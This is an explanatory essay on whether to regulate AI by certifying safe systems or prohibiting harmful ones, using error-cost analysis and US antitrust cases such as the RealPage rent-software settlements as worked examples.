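# Certifying safe AI behavior or prohibiting harmful AI behavior

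## The two designs and how they differ

Governments regulate risky activities in two basic ways. Under a certification design, the rule defines acceptable conduct, and those who prove that they meet the definition receive permission or legal protection. Driving licenses and drug approvals work like this. Under a prohibition design, the rule defines harmful conduct and leaves everything else lawful, so the authority or an injured person has to prove a breach. Fraud law is an example. Lawmakers now face this choice for artificial intelligence. Because it is often hard to prove either that an AI system is safe or that it has done harm, the design they choose largely determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

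### A landlord and a pricing program

A landlord who owns a few apartment buildings might want AI software to recommend rents, and the largest US vendor of such software is RealPage. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on its settlement with RealPage, the company's AI Revenue Management product drew on competing landlords' confidential rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Landlords who can't see such records keep rents down because they worry about losing renters to competitors. Software that uses competitors' records reduces that worry. A program that uses only the landlord's own records does little more than a careful manager could do with a spreadsheet. Both programs show a recommended rent, so they look alike on the screen.

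Under a prohibition, the landlord can start using the software without the vendor filing anything. The authority has to notice a problem, investigate it and prove that someone broke the law, which can take years. The law in this case is the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies in late 2022, and Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved settlements of nearly $360 million by October 2026. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. A judge has since approved the department's settlement with RealPage, which did not require the company to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV.

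Certification checks a product before it is used, whereas a prohibition is enforced afterward. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a Dallas property manager that agreed to settle, includes a version of certification. Before Willow Bridge uses an outside pricing product, it must give the department 30 days' written notice and submit a certificate in which the vendor confirms that the product meets a list of conditions. These conditions cover both the data the product uses when it runs and the data used to train it. The department therefore learns of the product before it sets any rents, and does not have to show that anyone's rent went up. RealPage's products need no certificate once the court has entered RealPage's separate judgment.

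These terms would bind only Willow Bridge, but a legislature could create a general certification scheme by imposing them on every landlord. That scheme would be fairly weak, because the vendor vouches for itself and no outsider has to test the product first.

### Four choices inside each design

Certification and prohibition each involve four choices: whether the rule describes good or bad conduct, who has the burden of proof, when conduct is judged, and how to treat conduct that nobody has classified. Lawmakers can make these choices separately, although people often speak of each design as a single package.

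The two designs differ because descriptions of good and bad conduct rarely cover every case between them. Suppose one rule forbids rent-setting software that uses rivals' confidential data, and another certifies software that uses only the landlord's own records. Neither covers a program that reads advertised rents on public websites and learns to raise the landlord's rents when they rise. Much of the disagreement over the two designs concerns cases like this.

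The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is insufficient. That side is the plaintiff in a Sherman Act case and the applicant under certification. The burden can also shift within one scheme. Willow Bridge must produce the certificates, but if the department later accuses it of breaching the judgment, the department must prove the breach by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it more likely than not occurred. A prohibition can also put some of the burden on the accused through a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the court accepts unless the accused overturns it.

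A prohibition can apply whether or not harm has occurred, and certification can take place after a system has been used. One provision of New York's 2025 law on rent software made it unlawful for landlords to set rents on recommendations from software performing a "coordinating function", whatever the resulting rent. A federal judge provisionally blocked the provision on free-speech grounds in September 2026, in what the court called a "close call", according to Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose a test of good conduct after use, in which sellers run their pricing algorithms, keep the data, and then pass a statistical audit of whether they competed.

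### License or safe harbor

Suppose the landlord's vendor cannot prove that its product is acceptable, and nobody else can prove that it is harmful. If the law requires a license, the landlord may not use the software. A license is permission that a person must have before acting, and acting without it is unlawful even if no harm follows. Under a safe harbor, the landlord may use the software. A safe harbor is a stated set of conditions under which conduct is protected from liability, either completely or through a presumption in its favor. Failing to meet those conditions is not an offense, but it leaves the landlord with the ordinary risk of a lawsuit, in which the plaintiff still has to prove the case.

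Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, has promoted state bills for voluntary certification. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, an AI company could ask an independent verification organization, a private body that assesses AI systems, to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care in some area of risk, such as children's safety. In return, it would get protection from certain legal claims. A company that declined would face the same lawsuits as before. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios that certified systems would still carry some risk, though less than the industry standard.

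Making the test compulsory turns it into a prohibition, even if the standard stays the same. In one option that Hartline and colleagues review, the regulator publishes formal specifications that rule out collusion, and every seller submits a proof that its algorithm satisfies them. The specifications describe acceptable algorithms, but any algorithm without a proof is illegal. The scheme therefore in effect bans every unproven algorithm, including those that don't collude but whose owners cannot produce the proof. Hartline and colleagues accordingly class it as a per se rule, the antitrust term for a ban that applies without inquiry into effects in the particular case. They class their own audit the same way, because failing it would itself be the violation.

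They defend a compulsory audit by arguing that sellers can feasibly run algorithms that pass it, so outlawing the rest would not harm the market. Any mandatory scheme depends on a similar assumption, because if many acceptable systems cannot pass, the authority ends up banning them for lack of evidence. The public pays only for the testing if every acceptable system can pass.

| Scheme | What the rule describes | Who must prove it | When | Conduct that nobody has proved good or bad |
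|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act lawsuit | Harmful agreements | Authority or plaintiff | Usually after the conduct | Lawful |
| Compulsory formal proof | Acceptable algorithms | Seller | Before use | Unlawful |
| Compulsory data audit | Competitive pricing | Seller | After a period of use | Unlawful |
| Voluntary AI certificate | A heightened standard of care | Company that opts in | When the company seeks protection | Left to ordinary law |

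### Three zones

Many legal schemes combine the two designs. The lawmaker protects some conduct from challenge, makes other conduct always unlawful, and leaves the rest to case-by-case judgment. In antitrust, courts judge the remaining conduct under the rule of reason, weighing its purpose and effects.

The proposed Willow Bridge judgment has roughly this structure. Willow Bridge may not use outside software that uses rivals' confidential data to set its rents, or software whose vendor rewards it for accepting recommendations. It also may not agree with a competing landlord on which product to use. Willow Bridge will not have a court-appointed monitor if all its outside products either carry a vendor's certificate or comply with RealPage's judgment.

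A product with no certificate falls between those ends. Willow Bridge is supposed to obtain one, but the judgment also covers the case in which it goes ahead without one. The department can then ask the court to appoint a monitor, and Willow Bridge may not oppose the request. The department selects the monitor, subject to the court's approval. The monitor can question staff, examine the books and hire consultants, and reports to the department every year. Willow Bridge pays for both the monitor and the consultants. This is stricter than the usual middle zone, where a firm hears from the authority only if someone complains. Greystar, which manages about 950,000 apartments, accepted a similar arrangement, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on its settlement.

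A protected zone and a forbidden zone can overlap, and the drafters then have to decide which one prevails. Willow Bridge's forbidden list covers software trained on other owners' confidential data, however old. RealPage's settlement lets the company train its models on some confidential data once the data is at least 12 months old and no longer comes from an active lease. The drafters gave priority to the protected zone, so Willow Bridge may use a product that complies with RealPage's terms even where Willow Bridge's own list would forbid it.

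### Two kinds of mistake

Both designs produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive occurs when an authority or court condemns, blocks or refuses to certify acceptable conduct. A false negative occurs when it allows, misses or certifies harmful conduct.

A flat ban on using other owners' confidential data would shut out a landlord who has just opened a building, because the software needs a rental history and the building has none. Borrowing figures from a distant city does nothing to soften competition with the neighbors, so the ban would produce a false positive. The RealPage settlement therefore makes an exception. If a property has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable property to draw on, RealPage may substitute another owner's data from a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same substitute for competing owners in one area.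 Hartline and colleagues see a much larger false positive in San Francisco's 2024 ban on automated rent-setting, which they read as covering all algorithmic pricing in the rental market. They object that it excludes software that would promote competition.

False negatives can come from a cutoff chosen for convenience. RealPage may not train its models on data from active leases, and the parties agreed to treat any lease record at least 16 months old as inactive. Only about 7 percent of leases run longer than 12 months, so the cutoff will seldom misclassify an active lease. But a two-year lease that began 16 months ago is still active, and RealPage could train on its terms.

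A more serious false negative involves no confidential data. Hartline and colleagues point to simulations in which pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error reached prices above the competitive level by interacting repeatedly in a market, without ever communicating. If rent software behaved this way, tenants would overpay under either design. Its vendor could truthfully certify that it used nobody's private records, and a prosecutor would have no case because US law does not treat collusion without communication as illegal.

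The designs make different mistakes when evidence is missing. A licensing authority that cannot tell whether the landlord's software is harmful keeps it off the market, which is a false positive if the software is harmless. Given the same evidence, a court applying a prohibition lets the software run, and this is a false negative if it is harmful. A voluntary safe harbor treats uncertified software the same way a prohibition does, but a harmful product that wrongly obtains the certificate is worse than one that merely escapes notice, because its owner now has a legal defense.

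Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, has a long record of both mistakes. Its core in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing among rivals, and section 2 forbids monopolizing a market. Authorities have enforced these prohibitions for more than a century, and for decades they also published safe harbors for arrangements they would normally not challenge. They have also had to deal with harmful and harmless conduct that looks the same. When every large landlord in a city raises rents by 5 percent in the same spring, nobody can tell from the rents alone whether they are colluding or each responding separately to a rise in demand.

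## How to weigh the cost of regulatory mistakes

When harmful and harmless conduct look alike, any rule strict enough to stop most of the harm will also stop some conduct that does none. Lawmakers can't avoid mistakes, but they can choose which kind to make more often. Error-cost analysis turns that choice into arithmetic. It adds up three costs for each possible rule and picks the rule with the lowest total:

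Expected cost = (acceptable cases wrongly stopped × benefit lost in each) + (harmful cases let through × harm done by each) + cost of running the system

The running cost includes more than the regulator's budget. *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (Manne, 2020) includes the costs of making and enforcing rules, complying with them, and obtaining and evaluating evidence.

Reducing one of these costs tends to raise another, a problem Lambert (2020) compares to whack-a-mole in *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century*. If courts make liability harder to prove, they condemn fewer innocent firms but let more guilty ones go. If they write a more detailed rule that separates the two better, firms, lawyers and judges spend more to work out what it requires. The rule with the lowest total cost will therefore usually tolerate some harm.

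### A worked example

In a made-up example, firms in one country deploy 1,000 AI systems a year, of which 50 are harmful. Each of the 950 acceptable systems brings a benefit of 1, in whatever unit the lawmaker prefers, such as a million dollars. Each harmful system does net harm H, which is the damage to others minus the system's value to its users.

Under a mandatory certificate, testers wrongly refuse 10 percent of the acceptable systems and pass 20 percent of the harmful ones, and the scheme costs 20 to run. Under a case-by-case prohibition, courts wrongly condemn 1 percent of the acceptable systems and miss 60 percent of the harmful ones, and the scheme costs 5 to run.

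| | Mandatory certificate | Case-by-case prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost from acceptable systems | 95 | 9.5 |
| Harm from systems let through | 10H | 30H |
| Running cost | 20 | 5 |
| Total with 50 harmful systems | 115 + 10H | 14.5 + 30H |
| Total with 10 harmful systems | 119 + 2H | 14.9 + 6H |

Leaving harm aside, losses under certification are 100.5 higher than under prohibition, but certification stops 20 more harmful systems. It is the better choice if those 20 would have done more than 100.5 in damage, which means an H above about 5. A lawmaker doesn't need to know H exactly, only whether a typical harmful system does more damage than five acceptable ones do good.

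The answer depends heavily on how common harmful systems are. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems are harmful, certification stops just 4 more of them than prohibition does, while its extra cost rises slightly to 104.1. The break-even rises to about 26, even though the tests are just as accurate and each harmful system is just as dangerous. Certification can therefore be worthwhile for a risky category of AI but not for AI in general.

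The comparison also depends on how accurate the test is. If the certificate passes half of the original 50 harmful systems instead of a fifth, the break-even is about 20. If it passes 60 percent, it catches no more than the courts do and costs more at any level of harm. A better test that cuts wrongful refusals from 10 percent to 2 percent lowers the break-even to about 1.2. Whether anyone can test a general AI system this accurately is a difficult question.

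Lawmakers have at least two other options. They can do nothing, which lets all 50 harmful systems through and causes 50H in harm. This gives the smallest total loss while H is below about 0.7. Or they can ban all 1,000 systems, which loses 950 in benefits if everyone obeys and enforcement is free. The ban gives the smallest total loss once H passes 83.5. As harm per system grows, the best policy therefore changes from no rule to prohibition, then to certification, then to a ban on all systems.

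Weighing benefits against harms this way requires a common unit, and people disagree about how to convert one into the other. *The Commensurability Myth in Antitrust* makes this objection to the way courts weigh business conduct. Even a court concerned only with competition has to make contested value judgments when it trades lower prices against better quality, present benefits against future ones, or one group of buyers against another. AI adds harder tradeoffs, such as a teenager's safety against an adult's convenience. The formula can't settle these, but a lawmaker can use it to see which value judgment the decision depends on and roughly how extreme that judgment would have to be to change the result.

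### Why antitrust came to fear false positives

Antitrust lawyers have argued for four decades about what to put into this formula. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a federal judge, accepted the goal of minimizing the three costs together in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1985, first published in 1984). He argued that wrongly condemning good conduct is usually worse than wrongly permitting bad conduct.

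The argument depends on how long each mistake lasts. If a court wrongly permits conduct that creates a monopoly, the monopolist's higher price attracts new rivals, who eventually bring it down, so the loss shrinks over time. If a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, its decision becomes a precedent, and firms in other markets give up the practice as well. Competition can't undo a precedent, so the benefit stays lost until a court overrules the decision. In a passage Lambert quotes, Easterbrook wrote that "the economic system corrects monopoly more readily than it corrects judicial errors". He conceded that the correction might take a long time.

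The cost of a regulatory mistake depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a wrongly permitted monopoly costs consumers 10 in its first year, and the yearly cost then halves each year as rivals enter. Its total cost approaches 20. Wrongly banning a practice worth 2 a year costs 20 after ten years and 40 after twenty. But if no rival appears and the monopoly continues to cost 10 a year, it costs 100 after ten years, and permitting it was a much worse mistake than the ban.

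Easterbrook also favored leniency because he thought most cooperation between firms is efficient, so a judge who declines to condemn it will be right more often than wrong. *Antitrust Error* (Devlin and Jacobs, 2010) sets out this argument before criticizing it. The claim that harmful conduct is uncommon has the same effect here as the drop from 50 harmful systems to 10 in the example above.

These ideas were influential. Lambert counted 635 law journal articles that had cited Easterbrook's article by June 2019, and the Supreme Court has drawn on the same reasoning to make antitrust cases harder to win. In a 2008 report, the Justice Department went further, proposing a general test under which it would act against a dominant firm only when the harm was substantially disproportionate to the benefit. The department's new leadership withdrew the report the following year.

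Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, defend the asymmetry and apply it to digital markets. They claim that the lure of monopoly profits limits the cost of missed harm better than the legal system limits the cost of wrongful condemnation, without claiming that markets correct themselves perfectly. Taking this as given, they conclude that antitrust plaintiffs should have to meet a higher standard of proof than the usual civil one, the preponderance of the evidence.

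In a simplified example, suppose a false positive causes a loss of 3, a false negative causes a loss of 1, and the court thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the conduct is harmful. Condemning the conduct has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, while permitting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. The court should therefore permit the conduct even though it is probably harmful, and condemn it only if the probability of harm exceeds 75 percent. In general, this threshold equals the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of both losses.

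The same formula supports a lower standard of proof if the costs are reversed. If a false negative costs 3 and a false positive costs 1, the court should condemn at any probability above 25 percent. The demand for stronger proof therefore depends on the premise about costs, which Wright and Mungan acknowledge is very difficult to test empirically.

### What the critics dispute

The critics object to assuming in advance which kind of error costs more, though few object to counting the cost of errors. Devlin and Jacobs first argue that even if each false positive (a wrongful condemnation) costs more than each false negative (a wrongful acquittal), courts may commit far more false negatives. If a wrongful condemnation costs 5 and a wrongful acquittal costs 1, but courts make ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful condemnation, the acquittals cost twice as much in total.

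They also think that Easterbrook overstated what society loses when a court bans a good practice. A firm that can't use its preferred method will use the next best one, so the loss is only the difference between the two. That difference may be small, and occasionally the firm discovers something better. Likewise, in the worked example, if a landlord whose software fails certification can switch to another program that is nearly as good, the loss from the false positive is much smaller than the full value of the software.

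Both sides cite the history of resale price maintenance, the practice by which a manufacturer sets the price at which shops may sell its goods. The Supreme Court made it illegal per se in 1911 and did not overrule that decision until 2007. Wright and Mungan see this as a clear case of a bad precedent lasting almost a century. Devlin and Jacobs reply that the courts soon let manufacturers get around the ban, notably in a 1919 decision that allowed a manufacturer to stop supplying a dealer. Each side is partly right, because the rule survived for 96 years but for most of that time did less harm than a fully effective ban would have.

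The critics have a stronger case on lasting monopolies. Devlin and Jacobs point to Microsoft, which used its control of the dominant computer operating system to disadvantage the Netscape browser and the Java programming language. Courts found against the company, but years later its operating system still had no effective challenger. Market pressure alone would hardly have restored competition when market pressure and legal remedies together could not. David Lewis, a former head of South Africa's Competition Tribunal, has likewise argued that monopolies in his country have not historically been short-lived.

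Lambert explains why new competitors struggle to challenge some monopolies. A dominant manufacturer can sign exclusive contracts with so many distributors that its rivals never grow large enough to match its costs. In markets such as social networking, a product becomes more valuable as more people join it, so a newcomer with a better product may still fail to attract users. Lambert keeps Easterbrook's formula but finds the claim about false positives "too categorical". Before deciding which kind of error to risk, a court should ask whether the market power is likely to be brief or durable. This version is the easiest to use outside antitrust because it requires estimating how long a particular harm will last instead of assuming the answer.

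Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts that the antitrust rules of the 1970s probably discouraged some useful conduct. But courts have since relaxed many of those rules, so defendants now start from a far more favorable position, and the old argument for loosening the rules does not by itself justify loosening them again. In his view, people who want to loosen them further overstate the number and importance of false positives and understate both for false negatives.

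The harshest critic of the error-cost framework is Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*. He traces its bias against enforcement to economists of the 1940s and 1950s, chiefly George Stigler and Milton Friedman, who held that competition nearly always prevails unless governments restrain it. By the time Easterbrook wrote, Hovenkamp argues, economists who studied industries were already abandoning that view because models of imperfect competition were easier to test and more useful. He thinks the framework survives mainly because of firms that profit from weak enforcement. His empirical claim matters more, since the motives of a framework's supporters don't settle whether it is right. He sees growing evidence that US antitrust policy, and merger policy in particular, went wrong in the mid-1980s. If he is right, courts and agencies have been making false negatives in antitrust for decades,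 and neither the market nor the legal system has corrected them quickly.

### Which premises carry over to AI

Easterbrook's claim that harm erodes assumes that the people harmed are customers who notice they are getting a bad deal and can take their business elsewhere. Some AI harms fit this pattern. If a tutoring program teaches badly, parents can cancel it, and competitors have a reason to offer a better one. High rents fit less well. They encourage developers to build more apartments, but tenants may overpay for years before those apartments are ready.

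Competition doesn't protect victims who aren't customers. A swindler who uses a voice-cloning program to impersonate someone's grandson may be satisfied with the product. The grandmother who loses her savings never bought it, so she can't punish the seller by taking her business elsewhere. Competition could even make things worse, because new entrants would offer cheaper and more convincing clones. The same problem arises when a hiring program screens out qualified applicants for unlawful reasons but satisfies the employer who pays for it.

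The case for leaning toward permission rests mainly on the market's ability to correct mistakes, and the market cannot correct irreversible harm. A monopoly price can fall next year, and courts can order the monopolist to repay its customers, but nobody can reverse a death, and a developer cannot recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The formula doesn't automatically favor strict rules, and its result becomes unstable when the possible harms are very large. In the earlier example, 49 of the 50 harmful systems might do harm of 1 each, while one could cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do harm of 5,000, the average harm is about 101 and a total ban is the best policy. If it would do harm of 500, the average is about 11 and certification is best. If it would do harm of 50, the average is about 2 and prohibition is best. The result depends entirely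 on an estimate that nobody can make with any confidence. A lawmaker in this position would do better to identify the kind of system that could cause the catastrophe and regulate it separately than to apply one average to all 1,000 systems.

The premise that bad rulings persist applies better to badly written standards than to wrongly refused certificates. If testers wrongly refuse a certificate, their decision need not bind any other developer, and the applicant can reapply with more evidence. The mistake may cause a few months' delay. But a badly written standard can shut out a whole class of acceptable systems. Like a bad precedent, it then affects every developer in that class until somebody amends it. Lawmakers can limit this harm by setting an expiry date or requiring regular revision, which a court cannot easily do with a precedent.

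Manne argues that courts are more likely to wrongly condemn a practice in new and fast-changing markets, and that the mistake does more harm there. Judges tend to distrust unfamiliar practices, and a mistaken ruling discourages later inventions as well as the one before the court. AI is certainly a new and fast-changing market, but officials who don't understand a new technology can also fail to see that it is dangerous. Because novelty makes both mistakes more likely, it is a better reason for investing in expertise than for always favoring the developer.

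Easterbrook's premise that most challenged conduct is beneficial probably holds for AI systems as a whole, since so many do mundane work such as sorting invoices. It may not hold within a narrow category. A legislature considering software that pools confidential rent data from competing landlords should ask how often that software is harmful, and it can infer very little about this from the rate of harm across all AI systems.

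### How strong the proof should be

The worked example treats the number of harmful and acceptable systems as fixed, but developers respond to the rule. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, warns that fixed costs for each type of error are a poor substitute for a model of behavior, because those costs change as people react. This matters most for prohibition, because a court that condemns a system after it has caused harm can't prevent that harm. The ruling helps by deterring other developers from deploying harmful systems, and it does damage if it deters developers of acceptable ones. The example's figure of 30H would therefore also be correct if fear of punishment kept 20 of the 50 harmful systems off the market and the other 30 all caused harm.

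In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) works out what this implies for the strength of evidence a court should require. A developer compares the benefit it would get from a system with the expected penalty, which is the chance that the authority examines the system, times the chance that the court then condemns it, times the size of the penalty. Developers of acceptable systems make the same comparison, because courts sometimes condemn those systems by mistake.

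Suppose the fine is 100 and the authority examines one system in ten. Courts condemn 60 percent of the harmful systems examined and 5 percent of the acceptable ones, so the expected fine is 6 for a harmful system and 0.5 for an acceptable one. If courts accepted weaker evidence, the two rates would rise to 70 percent and 10 percent, and the expected fines to 7 and 1.

The change affects only developers who were close to deciding the other way. It deters those with harmful systems worth 6 to 7 to them, and it chills those with acceptable systems worth 0.5 to 1. Say there are 3 developers in the first range and 40 in the second. If each harmful system does damage of 20, deterring the 3 saves about 40, net of what the systems were worth to their developers. Chilling the 40 loses about 30. The weaker standard is therefore worthwhile, but it would not be if each harmful system did damage of less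 than 16.5.

Kaplow applies this reasoning to two extreme cases. Courts should demand very strong evidence when a rule could discourage much good conduct, the harm is small, and most wrongdoers would go ahead anyway. They should accept weak evidence when the harm is extreme, punishment would readily deter wrongdoers, and few people would be discouraged from useful conduct. The preponderance standard requires the same strength of evidence regardless of these factors.

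A stricter standard of proof can even lead to more wrongful condemnations. When people are less afraid of being condemned by mistake, more of them engage in the acceptable conduct, so more of them come before the courts. If stricter proof also weakens deterrence, the authority will have more harmful acts to investigate, and so more chances to accuse the wrong person. Kaplow presents these as possibilities. How often they occur is an empirical question, as is how many developers abandon acceptable systems out of fear.

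Licensing needs a different calculation, because the authority is deciding about future conduct instead of punishing past conduct. Kaplow compares it to a doctor deciding whether to operate. The doctor considers how much surgery would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more than 50 percent likely to have the disease. Similarly, a drug regulator may approve a medicine that helps fewer than half of patients if it helps them dramatically and its side effects are mild. An authority licensing an AI system would therefore consider the probability that the system is harmful together with the size of the possible harm and benefit.

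The two designs also differ in which acceptable systems they eliminate. Fear of liability eliminates the systems worth least to their developers, who have the least reason to take the risk. A licensing office that relies on safety evidence will refuse valuable and marginal systems alike if their evidence is equally weak. In Kaplow's model, a wrongful refusal therefore usually loses more value than a deployment abandoned out of fear. The worked example leaves out this difference because it gives every acceptable system a value of 1.

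The argument has an important limit because Kaplow's model counts the benefit to the person who acts, while much of the value of an AI system may go to others. A free program that helps patients understand their medication might earn its developer almost nothing but help patients a great deal. Fear of lawsuits could lead the developer to abandon it early, while licensing would at least require someone to consider those benefits.

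### Before the harm or after it

A lawmaker must decide whether to check safety in advance or make firms pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

Firms often understand their products better than any official does, which is an argument for liability. A firm with that knowledge can choose the most effective precautions for itself, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to do so. AI developers usually know more about their own systems than officials do. But an authority that collects incident reports from the whole industry, or has secret intelligence about attackers, may know more about certain dangers than any one developer.

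The ability to pay matters because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Take a company with assets of $100 million and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's own expected bill is only $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend $3 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though doing so would save society a net $7 million. It also has less reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. A negligence rule reduces the problem, since a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing and so gains more from being careful, but the problem remains if the required care costs more than the firm's expected bill.

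Liability also fails if nobody sues. Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them, may be unable to identify the company behind it, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. But liability is often cheaper to administer, because a licensing office has to examine every system, including the harmless ones, while courts hear only the cases that somebody brings. This is why the certificate in the worked example costs four times as much to run as the prohibition.

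Shavell concludes that existing law broadly follows these considerations. Societies leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate many serious dangers to health and the environment. Liability suits some AI uses and regulation suits others. Renters discovered the RealPage software and sued together, and the defendants could afford to settle, so liability was at least workable. Liability would be much less workable against a small startup whose model helped an unidentified user make a biological weapon. The victims might never trace the weapon to the model, and if they did, the startup could pay only a tiny fraction of the damage.

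Lawmakers can also combine the two methods. An official who can't tell which developers pose the greatest risk might set a moderate minimum for all of them, such as basic security tests. Liability would then give the riskier developers a reason to do more than the minimum, as long as meeting it did not protect them from lawsuits.

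## How antitrust prohibits, from price-fixing to rent software

US antitrust law works mainly by prohibition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act condemns every contract "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains the people who sign it, so the section would forbid almost all business if read literally. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the statute prohibits only unreasonable restraints. Courts have since developed two ways to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable, and one requires much more evidence than the other.

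### Two ways to condemn an agreement

The per se rule applies to a few types of agreement that almost always harm customers, chiefly agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide a market. If two bakeries agree to charge at least $4 for a loaf, a plaintiff only has to prove that they agreed. The bakeries can't defend themselves by showing that $4 was a fair price, or that they were too small to affect the market. The Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), describes the presumption against such agreements as conclusive, meaning no evidence can overturn it.

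Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market. This normally means paying economists to work out which products compete there and how much market power the defendants have. The defendants can then point to a benefit of the agreement, such as better service. The plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way.

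Few plaintiffs get past the first step of the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a count of 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, of which 809 ended because the plaintiff had not shown a substantial harm to competition. Many of those plaintiffs may have had weak cases, so we can't tell from the count how many harmful agreements escaped. But a plaintiff with a good case can also lose because proof is so expensive, so the rule of reason risks false negatives. The per se rule is cheaper to apply but risks false positives, though not many if courts choose the forbidden types well.

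Price-fixing can also be a crime. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, lists maximum penalties of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and a $100 million fine for a company. Prosecutors must prove the agreement beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil case.

Because price-fixers usually keep their agreements secret, the Justice Department offers leniency to companies that confess early and rewards to whistleblowers. Daniel Glad, a senior department official, suggested in September 2026 that pricing software may increase the number of people who could inform. Engineers, salespeople and outside vendors may each know part of the arrangement, even if nobody knows all of it.

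### Why courts moved many practices to the rule of reason

The list of per se offenses used to be longer. In 1967 the Supreme Court added certain limits that manufacturers placed on where their dealers could resell goods, then removed them ten years later in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*. Sylvania, a television maker with 1 or 2 percent of the national market, had limited the number of dealers in each area and required them to sell only from approved locations.

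These limits reduced competition among Sylvania's dealers, but they gave each dealer a reason to pay for a showroom and trained staff. Without the limits, customers could choose a television in that showroom and then buy the same model for less at a discount store nearby. Sylvania's market share rose to about 5 percent, so the limits may have strengthened competition between Sylvania and larger brands.

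The Court later applied similar reasoning to limits on dealers' prices, moving maximum prices to the rule of reason in 1997 and minimum prices in 2007. The 2007 decision ended the long ban on resale price maintenance that both sides of the error-cost debate cite.

Some agreements between direct competitors also escaped the per se rule. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had literally fixed a price by licensing their music through organizations that charged a single fee. But a television network could hardly negotiate with every composer for every song, and the Court saw the joint license as a product that no composer could have offered alone.

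In each case the Court found a plausible benefit that a flat ban would destroy. It now reserves the per se rule for conduct that judges have seen often enough to predict that nearly every instance will be harmful. Easterbrook's warning that mistaken precedents last a long time supports the same caution. As a result, some plaintiffs who would have won under the old rules now can't afford to prove their case.

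Judges have little experience with pricing algorithms, so they disagree about which rule applies. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the renters' case against RealPage to proceed, but under the rule of reason. In 2024 a judge in Washington State accepted a per se claim against Yardi, another vendor of rent software. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists both rulings among conflicting decisions on pricing software.

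### Raising prices without an agreement

Both rules apply only to agreements, so they don't cover tacit collusion, in which firms make no agreement. The Third Circuit explains that section 1 requires something like a "meeting of minds" or a shared commitment to a common scheme, but firms can keep prices high without either.

If two gas stations on opposite sides of a road each sell 1,000 gallons a day at a profit of 40 cents a gallon, each earns $400 a day. If one cuts its price by 10 cents and the other takes a day to notice, the first might sell 1,800 gallons at a profit of 30 cents and earn $540. Once the other station matches the cut, each sells 1,000 gallons again but earns only $300. The owner who cut the price gains $140 on the first day and loses $100 every day after. If the other station matches the cut within a minute, there is almost no gain. Both owners can see this, so both leave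 the price where it is.

Drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had secretly agreed on the price. Pricing software can make this more likely because it reacts quickly. But better software doesn't always help sellers keep prices high. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts of demand can make a firm more tempted to undercut its competitors when customers are willing to pay more.

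In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained that the law has this gap because courts could not devise a workable remedy, not because this kind of pricing is desirable. A judge would have to order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

A gas station under such an order might have to ignore a competitor's price cuts as well as its price increases, although antitrust law is supposed to encourage matching price cuts. Requiring an agreement avoids this kind of false positive, but it creates a large false negative by allowing firms to keep prices high together without agreeing to. Breyer's objection may be weaker for pricing software, because its owner can change how it reacts to competitors' prices. Some economists have proposed banning pricing algorithms with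 certain properties.

### What a plaintiff needs to start a case

Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement when they sue, so they hope to find it in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. The Supreme Court made discovery harder to reach in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers had accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out.

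The Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out of the others' territories. Previously, a judge would dismiss a complaint only if no facts the plaintiff could prove would justify a remedy. Since *Twombly*, a complaint has to allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible. The Court was worried about the cost of discovery, which can run into millions of dollars and push innocent defendants to settle.

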